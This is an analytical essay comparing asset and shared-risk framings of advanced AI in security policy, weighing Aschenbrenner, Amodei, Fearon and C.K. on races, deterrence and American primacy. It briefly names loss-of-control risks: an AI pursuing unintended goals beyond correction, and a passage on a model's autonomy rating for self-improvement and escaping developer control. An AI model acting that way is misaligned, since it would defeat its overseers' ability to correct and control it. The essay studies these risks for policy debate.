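# Advanced AI as a National-Security Asset or a Shared International Risk

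## National security, international security and two ways of arguing about AI

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) has become a subject of security policy, and people make two main kinds of security argument about it. Some use an asset framing, describing AI mainly as a source of power in which their own state must gain and keep a lead over rivals. Others use a shared-risk framing, describing it mainly as a danger to all states that they can reduce only by acting together.

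Suppose a laboratory in a rival country trains an AI model more capable than any at home. An official who sees AI as a national-security asset would report that the rival has taken the lead. Its army may soon plan faster and its hackers may get into networks at home, so the official would recommend catching up and pulling ahead. An official who sees AI as a shared risk would report that the laboratory has built a system nobody fully understands. Because an accident with the system, or its theft, would hurt people in both countries, this official would recommend talking to the rival about testing and limits. Both officials can have their facts right and still disagree on the questions that E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory*, a short introduction to the field, applies to any claim about security: security for whom, from what, and by whom?

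### National and international security

National security means protecting one state, its people and its institutions from threats. International security means keeping states safe as a group, which includes avoiding both war between them and dangers that cross all borders.

Wolfers (1952), in *"National Security" as an Ambiguous Symbol*, warned that the phrase lets everyone put an attractive label on whatever policy they already favor. He also noted that "security" can mean either the absence of threats to what a nation values or the absence of fear that somebody will attack it. A nation's fear may not match the threat. When France asked for extra guarantees after the First World War, other members of the League of Nations suspected hysteria. Wolfers observed that people who invoke national security usually have protection through power in mind, although negotiation and compromise can sometimes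 protect a country too. So a treaty with a rival can be a national-security policy, even if its supporters rarely call it one.

National and international security can coincide. The United States gave up its biological weapons programme to reduce the risk that such weapons would spread to its adversaries. According to Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, this self-interested step lowered the risk of biological attack for the whole world. States first dismantled their programmes out of national interest, then negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention.

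National and international security can also conflict, and the usual example is naval. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but Jervis (1978) points out in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that such a fleet was bound to menace any other state with a coast, overseas trade or colonies. When Germany built a powerful navy before the First World War, the British Foreign Secretary, Edward Grey, complained that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain closer to Berlin. Jervis calls this half right. Germany's navy was an anti-British instrument, but the British tended to forget that they could seize German trade and colonies in any quarrel.

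### The security dilemma

Scholars call this pattern the security dilemma. When one state takes steps to make itself safer, it makes others less safe and prompts them to respond. Wolfers, who takes the term from John Herz, traces the problem to the weapons themselves, because nobody can reliably tell the power to resist an attack from the power to launch one. The rival assumes the worst and arms in turn, and the first state loses the safety it had gained. AI looks like a severe case, because a model that finds flaws in a country's own software so that engineers can repair them can find similar flaws in a rival's.

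How bad the dilemma gets depends on what each side wants, which Jervis shows with two games. In the Stag Hunt, hunters who all stay at their posts catch a stag and eat well, but if one runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing. A Stag Hunt between states is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint if it expects the other to do the same, and races only if it doesn't. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does best by racing, whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to a race. Here is how one side ranks the four possible outcomes, from best (1) to worst (4), with "racing" standing for Jervis's "defecting".

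| Outcome | Trust dilemma (Stag Hunt) | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 1 | 2 |
| We race, they hold back | 2 | 1 |
| Both race | 3 | 3 |
| We hold back, they race | 4 | 4 |

The two games differ only in the top two rows. In the trust dilemma, each side's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, so reassurance and inspection can change the result. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, reassurance is useless because each side does better by racing even if it is certain the other will hold back. Jervis adds that repeating the prisoner's dilemma indefinitely makes it much more like the trust dilemma. He also lists what helps cooperation in either game: larger gains from mutual restraint, smaller losses for the side that gets cheated, smaller rewards for cheating, greater losses from an all-out race, and more confidence that the other side will cooperate.

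The bottom row matters most because, in Jervis's view, fear of being the one who held back while the other raced drives the dilemma more strongly than anything else. A hunter who will starve tonight without food is likely to take the rabbit even if he likes venison and trusts his friends. Jervis finds the same reasoning in the American debate over whether to rush the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead. Supporters replied, "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain." Anyone who believes that the first state to build very powerful AI wins outright is reasoning as the supporters did, and assumes that being cheated would be about as damaging as it could be.

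Some arguments for racing also leave out one possible case. In a 1903 British army memo, W. G. Nicholson weighed whether Britain should build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. He considered what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. He never mentioned the possibility that neither would. Jervis notes that this omission strongly biased the analysis. An argument about AI that considers only "we win", "they win" and "both race" similarly leaves out the possibility that neither side races.

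This does not prove that restraint is wise, because that depends on the opponent. Wolfers placed states on a spectrum. States at one end will attack whenever they expect to succeed, and only strength protects against them. States at the other end would not attack even if given the opportunity, and arming against them creates the danger it was supposed to prevent. A government can never be certain where its opponent falls, though Wolfers, writing in 1952, put the Soviet Union at or very near the aggressive end. The security dilemma is therefore a strong objection to arming against a frightened rival but a weak one to arming against a predatory rival, and much of the disagreement about AI is over which kind of rival China is.

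### Securitization

In the 1990s, scholars of the Copenhagen School, chiefly Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver, asked how an issue comes to count as a threat. They called this process securitization, in which political actors present an issue as a threat so grave that it justifies exceptional measures. Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), and Stritzel's *Towards a Theory of Securitization* (2007) critiques it.

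The theory has four main parts. First, someone with standing speaks, such as a minister or a commission. Second, the speaker claims that something threatens the survival of a "referent object", the theory's term for whatever needs protecting, traditionally the state. Third, an audience accepts or rejects the claim. Fourth, if the audience accepts it, the speaker gains room for measures that people would otherwise resist, such as secrecy or bypassing normal procedure. The theory treats speaking as a political act in itself, just as making a promise is an act rather than a description.

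An issue can be securitized whether the danger is real or imaginary. Scholars of securitization study whether the claim of danger persuades its audience and what happens next. Stritzel complains that they are vague about who that audience is. There may be several audiences, it is hard to say when one of them is "persuaded", and a model of speaker and audience fits a dictatorship badly. This makes the theory harder to apply to AI, because the audience in Washington might be Congress, the voters or the companies that own the models, and the audience in Beijing is even harder to identify.

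President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers of models above a certain threshold to report how they trained and evaluated them. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells count this as normal politics, since drug and aircraft makers face comparable rules. They think securitization would probably be needed before a government or an international agency could register, monitor and control every AI system above some level of capability.

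The same study sorted 25 American texts by their language. Some use what it calls a threat logic, naming an adversary, stressing urgency and justifying exceptional measures. Others use a risk logic, describing conditions that might lead to harm and proposing to manage them through regulation. A 2019 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body that advised the President and Congress, refers to China 696 times. Passages about militarization make up 10.67 percent of the report's coded content, compared with 1.60 percent in Biden's order. Passages about regulation make up 3.34 percent of the report and 20.32 percent of the order. The researchers offer two possible explanations for the gap, first the mandates of the two bodies and then the administration in office. They call their evidence on the second inconclusive, and comparing one commission under Trump with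 one order under Biden cannot separate the two.

### Macrosecuritization

Buzan and Wæver (2009), in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, introduced the word macrosecuritization for cases in which a speaker presents humanity, or another group larger than a state, as the thing under threat. Such a claim can present many national fears as parts of one larger threat. Sears (2020), in *Existential security*, goes furthest and proposes a security policy in which humankind is the thing to be protected and human survival is the core value.

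Securitizing a threat on behalf of all humanity is difficult. The Copenhagen School had long held that most securitization happens among states and similar groups, because they easily cast one another as threats and because a speaker for all of humanity struggles to find an audience. Humanity has no equivalent of the visible "other" across the border that strengthens a state's sense of itself. It also has no authority that could act for it, so success depends on agreement among the great powers, whose rivalry Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, following Sears, hold mainly responsible for earlier failures. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, a work on nuclear risk, concludes that protecting humanity succeeds only if states come to see it as part of their own national security.

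Measures taken for national security may sometimes make other countries safer too. A government that fears AI-assisted bioweapons at home may require safeguards from its developers, which also protect people abroad. It may force companies to guard their "weights", the numbers that make up a trained model, purely to stop China from copying them, and thereby keep the model from terrorists as well. But a state that believes a rival is about to build a transformative system may bomb the rival's data centres. All three examples come from Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, who conclude that the choice of referent object (whoever or whatever is to be protected) matters less than how speakers frame the threat and which measures they pick. Their cases give me no reason to doubt this.

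Vocabulary is a further obstacle. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, mapped which words appear near one another in official AI documents of the European Union, the United States and China from 2023 to 2025. In the American texts, "robustness" and "reliability" appear near "safety". The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and is most closely tied to "stability". These patterns suggest that two governments could sign a statement about "AI safety" with different dangers in mind, though they cannot show what officials privately intend.

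### The two arguments, premise by premise

The asset framing is roughly the following chain of premises. People who hold the shared-risk framing typically reject the ones marked "disputed".

1. AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans may arrive soon enough to matter for policy now.
2. The state that builds it first gains a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals. (Disputed)
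3. A rival is trying to build it first and would carry on if we stopped. (Disputed)
4. The state that builds it will be able to control it. (Disputed)
5. Therefore our state should build it first, keep the means of building it from rivals, and hold the lead.

The shared-risk framing starts from the same place. Here "disputed" marks what its opponents typically reject.

1. AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans may arrive soon enough to matter for policy now.
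2. Any state that builds it, ours included, risks loss of control: the AI pursues goals its developers did not intend, and nobody can correct it any longer. (Disputed)
3. Such an accident, or misuse by criminals or terrorists, could harm every country, and being ahead is no protection. (Disputed)
4. A race makes both more likely, because each side takes less care.
5. Rivals will hold back if they expect us to do the same and each side can check on the other. (Disputed)
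6. Therefore states should agree on limits and on ways to verify them.

The deepest disagreement is over whether a state can control the advanced AI it builds. Advocates of the asset framing assume it can, and they can easily leave this unstated because no one doubts that a navy can control its warships. If the assumption is wrong, the state that wins the race will be the first to have an accident. The shared-risk argument is weakest in its assumption that rivals will also hold back. If they cheat, the state that held back faces both their lead and the danger of the technology. Many who favor racing would agree that a close race is reckless, but would reply that a large lead gives a state time to be careful.

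Both chains of argument are deliberately simplified, and the same speaker often uses both. Biden's order treated AI as something to regulate and listed dangers to national security among the reasons. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* identifies the "free world" as what needs protecting and the United States as its champion against China. Neither framing settles how quickly to develop or release AI. A government that values its lead may delay a release to keep spies from stealing the model. Someone who fears for all of humanity may want a careful developer to hurry because they think a careless one would otherwise build advanced AI first.

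AI fits both descriptions, so the United States and China can each be right to fear the other's AI as well as their own. AI could bring military and economic strength to whoever has more of it, as a new weapon or industry would, so a rival's gain can be a real loss. But if developers lose control of it, AI may also cause harm that they never chose and that spreads across borders, as a pathogen does. And because people can copy software, a capability that a state builds for its own use may reach criminals or terrorists whom no government controls, which gives rival governments a common interest in keeping their monopoly on force.

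## "Situational Awareness" and the argument for American primacy

Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI employee who had worked on controlling very capable AI, made a detailed case for treating AI as an asset in his book-length essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected companies to build AGI by about 2027 and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field, before the end of the decade. He saw the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), other dictatorships, terrorists with stolen models and the AI systems themselves as threats to the free world, and he wanted the United States to lead an alliance of democracies against them. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024) lists him as the founder of an investment firm focused on AGI, so he stood to gain if people believed him, though that doesn't make his argument wrong.

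In the closing chapter, *V. Parting Thoughts*, Aschenbrenner calls his view "AGI realism" and gives it three tenets. The first is that superintelligence is a matter of national security, because it will be the most powerful weapon anyone has built. The second is that America must lead. The third is that America must not mishandle the task, because people could use the new weapons to destroy one another or fail to control the AI. He contrasts this view with those of "doomers", who he says ignore the authoritarian threat and want to pause AI indefinitely, and "e/accs" (effective accelerationists), who he says deny the risks and want to build quickly. He therefore accepts much of the shared-risk framing's account of the danger and disagrees mainly about the remedy. He also writes that he is almost certainly wrong about important parts of the story.

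### From AGI to a deal with China

The argument begins with AI that can do the work of AI researchers. In the chapter *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner estimates that by about 2027 the available chips could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, and soon run them at ten or more times human speed. When he wrote, human researchers were making AI algorithms about three times as efficient each year, or tenfold every two years. He thinks automated researchers could fit ten years of that progress into one, making algorithms 100,000 times as efficient, and that this intelligence explosion could take AI from human level to far beyond it in perhaps less than a year.

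Aschenbrenner sees computing power as the biggest obstacle, since all the automated researchers would have to share the same chips for their experiments. He replies that his argument needs only a tenfold speed-up from a million times more research effort, and that researchers who never made careless mistakes would waste far fewer experiments. He also concedes that the last tenth of a researcher's job may be hard to automate, which he guesses would cause a delay of a couple of years.

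The state that controls these systems then uses them to develop weapons. *The Free World Must Prevail*, the chapter with most of the geopolitical argument, uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead is worth. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, which at least matched the American-led coalition in numbers and had had plenty of time to dig in. The coalition destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war, losing 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and over 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the result to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technologies such as guided munitions, stealth and tank sights that worked in dust storms. If superintelligence compresses a century of military progress into less than a decade, a lead of two or three years would be worth as much as a lead of 20 or 30 years was then.

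He goes further and says the leader could probably destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival used them. Better sensors would locate submarines and mobile launchers, mouse-sized drones would sabotage the weapons, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every missile. He thinks a lead of only months might be enough in a fast intelligence explosion.

In 2024 Aschenbrenner judged Chinese developers to be well behind but able to catch up. Chinese factories could already make chips about as advanced as those in Nvidia's A100, and over ten years China had built roughly as much new electricity capacity as the United States has in total. Chinese spies could steal the algorithms from American companies.

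Aschenbrenner considers losing intolerable because it might be permanent. Robots built to obey a dictator could not refuse orders or join a coup, as human police and soldiers can. He fears that a dictatorship armed with superintelligence would therefore, unlike all past ones, never end. He doesn't want to rest the case on American values being the right ones. He says that nobody knows which values are right, so he favors a political system in which people can keep correcting their mistakes. He also admits that he doesn't know what the CCP intends, but he plans for the worst because he thinks defeat could be irreversible. Jervis put this fear at the center of the security dilemma, and Aschenbrenner assumes that the consequences of being overtaken are about as bad as they could be.

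A large lead would also let the United States do more for safety. With a two-year lead, it could pause for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion, or give a large share of its chips to alignment research (work on making AI do what its developers intend), and still be ahead. Aschenbrenner calls this "cashing in" part of the lead. If the lead were only two months, he expects the United States would keep racing with no margin.

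In the last step, once it is clear that the United States will win, it offers China and other adversaries a settlement. They get a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise that the United States will not interfere in their affairs. In return, they accept safety rules and a ban on spreading the most dangerous technology. Aschenbrenner's model is the nuclear nonproliferation regime, in which states got help with civilian nuclear power in exchange for not building nuclear weapons, and American military power backed the bargain.

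He calls a safety treaty before that point "fanciful", and explains why by comparing two kinds of nuclear agreement. In the 1980s, Washington and Moscow could agree to cut their arsenals because each would still have thousands of warheads, so a side that cheated by building a few hundred more would gain little. An agreement to have no warheads would be far more fragile, because a country that cheated with a secret crash programme could overwhelm everyone else. If a few months' lead in AI really is decisive, a treaty to hold back would be similarly fragile. The same premise therefore supports both the case for racing and the case against an early treaty. If a short lead is not decisive, cheating gains less and a treaty is easier to keep.

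### Amodei and the chips

In December 2024 and January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released two models that came close to American ones at lower cost. Dario Amodei, who heads the American AI company Anthropic, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that this made American limits on chip sales to China more important, though some people took it as proof that the limits had failed. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to need millions of chips and to arrive, most likely, in 2026 or 2027. American companies would have the chips. If China had them too, the world would be "bipolar", and he feared that China would direct more of its talent and money to military uses and pull ahead. Otherwise, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while. Because AI can help build better AI, he wrote, "a temporary lead could be parlayed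 into a durable advantage".

Amodei's claim is more cautious than Aschenbrenner's. He says a durable advantage is possible, but that it is unclear whether a world with one AI power would last. Aschenbrenner worries most about stolen algorithms, while Amodei focuses on limiting rivals' access to hardware, which is harder to hide. He argues that smugglers can conceal a billion dollars' worth of chips, but hardly a hundred billion. He says the goal is to stop authoritarian countries from gaining military dominance while letting them enjoy AI's benefits in science and medicine. Yet in the outcome he prefers, the United States and its allies might take a "commanding and long-lasting lead", which an official in Beijing would have trouble distinguishing from American dominance.

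Amodei was still defending chip controls in January 2026. According to TBPN Digest's *Dario Amodei at Davos* (2026), he likened selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. In his later essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he describes powerful AI as a rite of passage for the whole species and doubts that our political systems are mature enough to handle it. By September 2026, in "We Must Pace the Frontier", he was calling for companies to coordinate on the pace of progress and for global cooperation. These positions are compatible, since somebody who wants more time to be careful may want everyone to slow down and the rival to stay behind. But he no longer relied on the American lead alone to provide that time.

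### Winning battles and winning wars

The Gulf War shows what better weapons can do to an army that isn't ready for them. It is weaker evidence that the winner can impose its will on a whole country, which is what decisive advantage means. States fight most wars for limited aims, and the 1991 coalition wanted Iraq out of Kuwait and stopped once it had achieved that. After 2003 the United States occupied all of Iraq but could not impose the form of government it wanted, and it failed in Afghanistan too. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, points out that neither failure was due to a lack of military capacity. He expects AI-written propaganda to make an occupier's job harder, because people who suspect that a machine wrote the friendly messages will resist more stubbornly.

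A supporter of Aschenbrenner could answer that robots change this. The United States left Afghanistan partly because it was no longer willing to lose soldiers and money, and an army of cheap machines would reduce both losses. But a government that ruled a foreign population through robot police would be doing what Aschenbrenner fears a dictator would do. If the United States wouldn't do that, its advantage would be less decisive in practice than in theory.

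Militaries also adapt. Weisiger notes that both sides in Ukraine answered drones with jamming systems and netting, and any weapon that gives one side an edge becomes the other side's first target. An army run by AGI would keep losing its machines, and the speed of its factories would limit how hard it could fight. He also doubts that intelligence alone can guarantee victory, because a competent enemy makes itself hard to predict. Germany's plan for conquering France in 1940 was a gamble, since French and British generals could have cut off and surrounded the attackers if they had diverted their forces to the Ardennes in time. A superhuman planner might have chosen the same plan, but the risk would have remained. Weisiger concedes that the gap between armies that use AI well and armies that don't would widen, and that an unprepared army would do very badly.

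Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, makes a related case more bluntly. He regards war as a costly kind of bargaining among people prepared to kill and die, and argues that better machine prediction does not change this. He worries that governments will stumble into long wars because they expect AI to win them quickly. He also describes much talk of decisive AI as securitization, and notes that AI companies and defence contractors both profit from the fear of losing to China. He puts the chance of AGI appearing by 2041 at about zero, but his other arguments do not depend on that forecast.

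### Could AI disarm a nuclear state?

The political scientist James Fearon bases his objection on the fact that China has nuclear weapons and Iraq did not. His argument appears in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). The RAND Corporation, an American policy research organization, commissioned the collection with Perry World House, a center at the University of Pennsylvania.

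Fearon argues that nuclear weapons changed war because a state can use them on an enemy's cities without first defeating the enemy's army. North Korea's economy is tiny next to that of the United States, China or South Korea, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion by any of them. Before 1945, such a country would have needed a great power as an ally. Fearon compares the older kind of war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, and a conflict between nuclear states to an auction, in which each side bids by running a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more may win the auction even if it is weaker. AGI would bring back the older kind of war only if it gave its owner either a first strike that removes the other side's ability to retaliate or an almost perfect defence.

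A first strike would have to deal with submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles all at once. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and the attacker could never rehearse them against the real target. To use invented numbers, if an attacker must destroy 200 weapons and has an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying them all is about 13 percent. The attacker would also need to know that the figure was 99 percent, and Fearon doubts that even AGI could reliably estimate the odds of an attack nobody can test. The defender can also add decoys, hide its submarines in large lakes and cut its command systems off from outside networks. Fearon cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining readings from so many sensors may be too hard for any possible computer.

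Missile defence would face similar trouble, because the attacking missiles could change course at random and travel among decoys. Even an impenetrable shield would only push the other side to deliver bombs another way. Smugglers get huge volumes of drugs across borders, and Fearon sees no reason to think they couldn't bring in small nuclear devices too. Russia has already responded to American missile defence by developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that a missile shield would not stop.

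Defenders of decisive advantage can always credit AGI with another power, such as finding the smuggled bombs or controlling the minds of the generals. Fearon compares this to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. He argues that if AGI can do anything physics allows, racing for it makes little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with such powers.

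Fearon does allow for large effects short of disarmament. AGI could help a state seize territory from a non-nuclear neighbor, or marginal territory from a nuclear-armed one, just as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. Better targeting might help China knock out American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. AI that fixed all of its owner's security holes while disabling the enemy's communications could make a conventional attack much stronger, at least for a time. States that feared for their deterrents would also build more weapons, which would be dangerous. Fearon expects the more serious threats to come from terrorists and small groups that gain access to biological and other weapons through AGI.

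If Fearon is right, a lead in AI would not let the United States or China dictate to the other, since each could still destroy the other's cities. Both the hope and the fear behind the asset argument would therefore be smaller.

The best reply is that a large enough lead differs in kind from any lead these scholars have studied. Both sides in Ukraine have been able to adapt because neither is far ahead of the other. If one side's weapons improved ten times as fast, the other would be building defences against drones that its enemy had already replaced. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to substitute for human researchers would drive a century of technological progress in a decade. Fearon himself says that a defender needs time to respond. And Aschenbrenner's argument doesn't depend on a perfect first strike if the thousands of interceptors he describes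 can catch the few missiles that survive it.

This reply is stronger for research than for manufacturing. Turning an idea for a weapon into something an army can use takes production lines, training and many thousands of small decisions. Aschenbrenner expects robots to do most of that work, so his military premise requires a revolution in manufacturing as well as in research. It also requires that China neither notice nor react while the factories are being built, although smuggling a few bombs or adding decoys takes far less industry than building a perfect defense. On present evidence, the premise is plausible against countries without nuclear weapons but speculative against China, the country it is meant to cover.

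A government may act on the premise even if it is false. In the same collection, Karl Mueller stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, and Miles Brundage warns that a state that thought its deterrent was about to fail might feel compelled to strike first. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024), an early response to Aschenbrenner, warns that leaders who thought a contest over AI was existential could justify almost anything to win it. It recalls how the domino theory led the United States into Vietnam. Much of the paper's technical evidence against AGI by 2027 is out of date, but this warning doesn't depend on that evidence.

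### How long leads last

Aschenbrenner raised an objection to his own plan, that even an overwhelming American lead is worth little if China can steal it. He wrote that American companies were handing the secrets of AGI to the CCP "on a silver platter", and he thought that someone could explain the key algorithms in an hour-long call. A spy who copied a model's weights would also save China the work of training its own, and a Chinese developer who took fewer precautions could then overtake the American one. In June 2024 he predicted that without much tighter security the crucial breakthroughs would leak within 12 to 24 months. That period has passed, but outsiders can't easily check the prediction because a successful thief would have good reason to keep the theft secret. For the same reason, if he was right about security, the United States could lose its lead without anyone in Washington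 knowing.

Rivals can also catch up by legitimate means. In 2024 Aschenbrenner observed that a Chinese model, Yi-Large, had roughly matched GPT-4 more than a year after OpenAI released it. Early in 2025 Amodei judged that DeepSeek-V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older. DeepSeek's next model, R1, essentially matched OpenAI's first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, about four months after OpenAI previewed one. Amodei thought this four-month gap was misleadingly small, because the training method was so new that a little spending produced large gains. He expected companies with more chips to pull away as the method became more expensive.

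The evidence from 2026 is more limited and mixed. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, found that the essay's clearest mistake was its prediction that open-source models would fade. Anyone can download and build on such models, so their survival makes it harder for one country to stay far ahead. But according to TBPN Digest, Amodei said at Davos that Anthropic had almost never lost a business contract to a Chinese model, and that Chinese AI leaders blamed the chip embargo for holding them back. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and customers may avoid Chinese models for reasons other than quality.

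Leads between American companies also matter. Aschenbrenner describes Google as far behind when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 and a serious rival a year and a half later. Amodei expected several American companies to have the millions of chips that the most powerful AI would need. A country can therefore be two years ahead while none of its companies is more than a few months ahead of the next. In that case, any company that spent six months on safety while its rivals did not would risk falling behind them. Someone would have to make all the companies slow down together to "cash in" the national lead.

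None of these gaps settles how large a lead would be during an intelligence explosion, because the progress made in the same number of months could vary greatly. Eight months of progress make algorithms about twice as efficient at the pace Aschenbrenner gave for 2024, but about 2,000 times as efficient at the pace he expects from automated researchers. The gaps of 2024 and 2025 date from when people still did most of the research, so they don't refute him. They do suggest that the leader would start the explosion months ahead, and it would have to use that lead to build working weapons before its rival stole the method, found it independently or took steps to protect its deterrent.

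## Does American security amount to international security?

Even if the United States kept its lead, other countries might be no safer for it. *National Security Is Not International Security: A Critique of AGI Realism* makes this objection. Conrad Kunadu, a student of international relations at Oxford, posted it as C.K. on the Effective Altruism Forum on 2 February 2025, in response to Aschenbrenner's essay and Amodei's on DeepSeek. He wrote it quickly, said his views were still changing, and aimed to show only that AGI realism isn't obviously right.

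One reader questioned the word "realism". In international relations, realists hold that states compete for power because no authority stands above them, and many realists want a balance of power that restrains every state, including the United States. The reader thought the case for racing came more from people who see this century as a struggle between democracy and autocracy. C.K. agreed and replied that the name was Aschenbrenner's. C.K. thought a consistent realist would expect American superintelligence to provoke unprecedented resistance, and not only from China.

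### How an American lead could make the world less safe

States that fear a much stronger state often arm themselves and form alliances against it. Scholars call this counterbalancing, and C.K. thinks a larger American lead may provoke more of it. Amodei had hoped for a "unipolar" world, in which only the United States and its allies have the most powerful AI. C.K. was surprised by how casually Amodei wrote this, because scholars have argued for decades over whether peace is most likely with one great power, two, or several. Kenneth Waltz, the best-known realist of his generation, favored two because each can watch and respond to the other.

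C.K. also relies on power transition theory, which A.F.K. Organski set out in 1958. According to this theory, war is most likely when a rising state threatens to overtake the dominant one, as Germany threatened Britain before 1914. But Organski also thought that a large imbalance of power favors peace, because the stronger state can get what it wants without fighting and the weaker one would be foolish to attack. That conclusion supports the case for racing. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) also opposes the race, and it cites this passage from Organski as part of the intellectual basis for racing.

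The fear of counterbalancing comes from a rival theory to Organski's, in which states combine against the strongest one. If Organski is right, a wide and lasting American lead would be peaceful, and the danger would come when the lead was small or about to disappear. The leads of 2024 and 2025 lasted months, and a race that close would keep both countries near that point. A government that expected its rival to overtake it might attack before that happened. Organski's theory therefore supports C.K. only if C.K. is right that an AI lead won't last.

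C.K. adds that no state has become globally dominant since 1688 without conflict. This claim rests on only a handful of cases. In the latest, the United States became dominant without fighting the Soviet Union directly, but he counts it as a conflict because the Cold War was, in his words, "pretty hot".

Even unrivalled armed forces might not give the United States control over how other countries build AI. C.K. argues that a hegemon also needs economic influence, institutions that others see as legitimate, a culture that doesn't seem imposed, alliances that benefit the junior partners, and the ability to provide services that other states rely on, such as safe shipping lanes. The United States was arguably at its most dominant just after the Soviet Union collapsed, yet it withdrew from Somalia, did little about Russia's war in Chechnya, and failed to stop India and Pakistan from testing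 nuclear weapons in 1998.

An AGI realist could answer that the America of the 1990s had far less power than superintelligence would bring. But if controlling AI everywhere takes more dominance than any state has ever had, C.K. worries that Washington will keep seeking more dominance over China and that extreme measures will begin to look reasonable.

Allies might not stay loyal either. C.K. takes the Sino-Soviet split of the 1960s as a sign that great inequality of power can divide allies. He also cites Britain's exit from the European Union to show that shared liberal values hold countries together only loosely. Neither example is strong, because the Sino-Soviet quarrel was partly about ideology and Britain stayed in NATO. His better example is the Non-Aligned Movement, whose members stayed out of both Cold War blocs although they might have gained by joining the richer one. An ally without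 comparable AI would depend on the United States for its defence and much of its economy, and some governments would give up a lot to avoid that.

C.K. also asks whether there is a sharp line between very capable AI and superintelligence. If there is, the first country to cross it might be able to stop everyone else from following, and he says an American win would then clearly be better than a Chinese one. If AI improves gradually instead, China could come second and still have systems good enough to entrench its government or cause a catastrophic accident.

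This reasoning leads to the outcome that worries C.K. most. If the race left the United States without its trade ties, its partners and its reputation for fairness, the country could make others build AI safely only by threatening them with war, and it would have to keep threatening them for as long as it wanted them to obey.

Aschenbrenner's plan includes a settlement with China as well as threats. But once one side has a decisive advantage, only its own restraint makes it keep its promises. Chinese leaders who foresee this have a reason to resist before the United States gains that advantage.

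### Choosing what to treat as a threat

C.K. thinks governments can treat some advanced AI as a security matter without treating all of it that way. He starts from securitization theory, which holds that people decide what counts as a threat. In 1994 the United Nations Development Programme began to describe problems such as hunger and disease as matters of "human security", although these problems had not suddenly become worse. More recently, conflicts involving Russia led governments to take energy supplies more seriously as a security issue.

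For AI, he would concentrate on the unrestricted release of dangerous models, very rapid gains in capability, and the use of AI in weapons and military infrastructure. He would not treat every step towards superintelligence as a threat. He thought Americans drew the wrong lesson from DeepSeek's R1, worrying that the company was Chinese when they should have worried more that anyone could download the model. Far fewer people discussed OpenAI's o3-mini, which at about the same time became the first model that the company rated "medium risk" for autonomy, a measure that covers self-improvement and escaping from the developer's control.

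He cites as a precedent the distinction between strategic nuclear weapons, which can cripple a whole country, and tactical ones, which are for use on a battlefield. He says this distinction allowed strict rules on tactical weapons while states kept strategic ones for deterrence. The history is closer to the reverse. The main treaties between Washington and Moscow limited strategic weapons and did not cover most tactical ones. The example still shows that governments can agree on one category of weapons without agreeing on the rest.

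AI is harder to divide into categories. The same general-purpose model may write software, plan a military operation and help someone design a virus, so a government can't restrict the dangerous ability as it would restrict a type of missile. But it can regulate what developers do with the model, such as publishing its weights or connecting it to weapons. C.K.'s proposal is therefore most practical for release and military use. "Rapid acceleration", the part of the race that AGI realists care about most, is harder to separate from progress in general.

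### Three claims about American primacy

C.K.'s title suggests that AGI realists confuse national with international security. Whether they do depends on which of three claims they are making.

| Claim | What would refute it | Do AGI realists make it? |
|---|---|---|
| National and international security are the same thing | A step that makes one state safer and others less safe | No |
| American primacy is enough to make the world safe | A catastrophe that could happen despite American primacy | Not openly, but parts of their argument depend on it |
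| American primacy is the best available means of making the world safe | An alternative with better prospects | Yes |

Aschenbrenner can't believe that American security and international security are identical, because he accepts in his third tenet that a mishandled American programme could endanger every country, including the United States.

He wrote that the United States must "use that lead to enforce safety norms on the rest of the world", so he did not say that leading is enough. The outcome depends on what the leader does next. Amodei was even more cautious, because he thought it was unclear whether a unipolar world would last.

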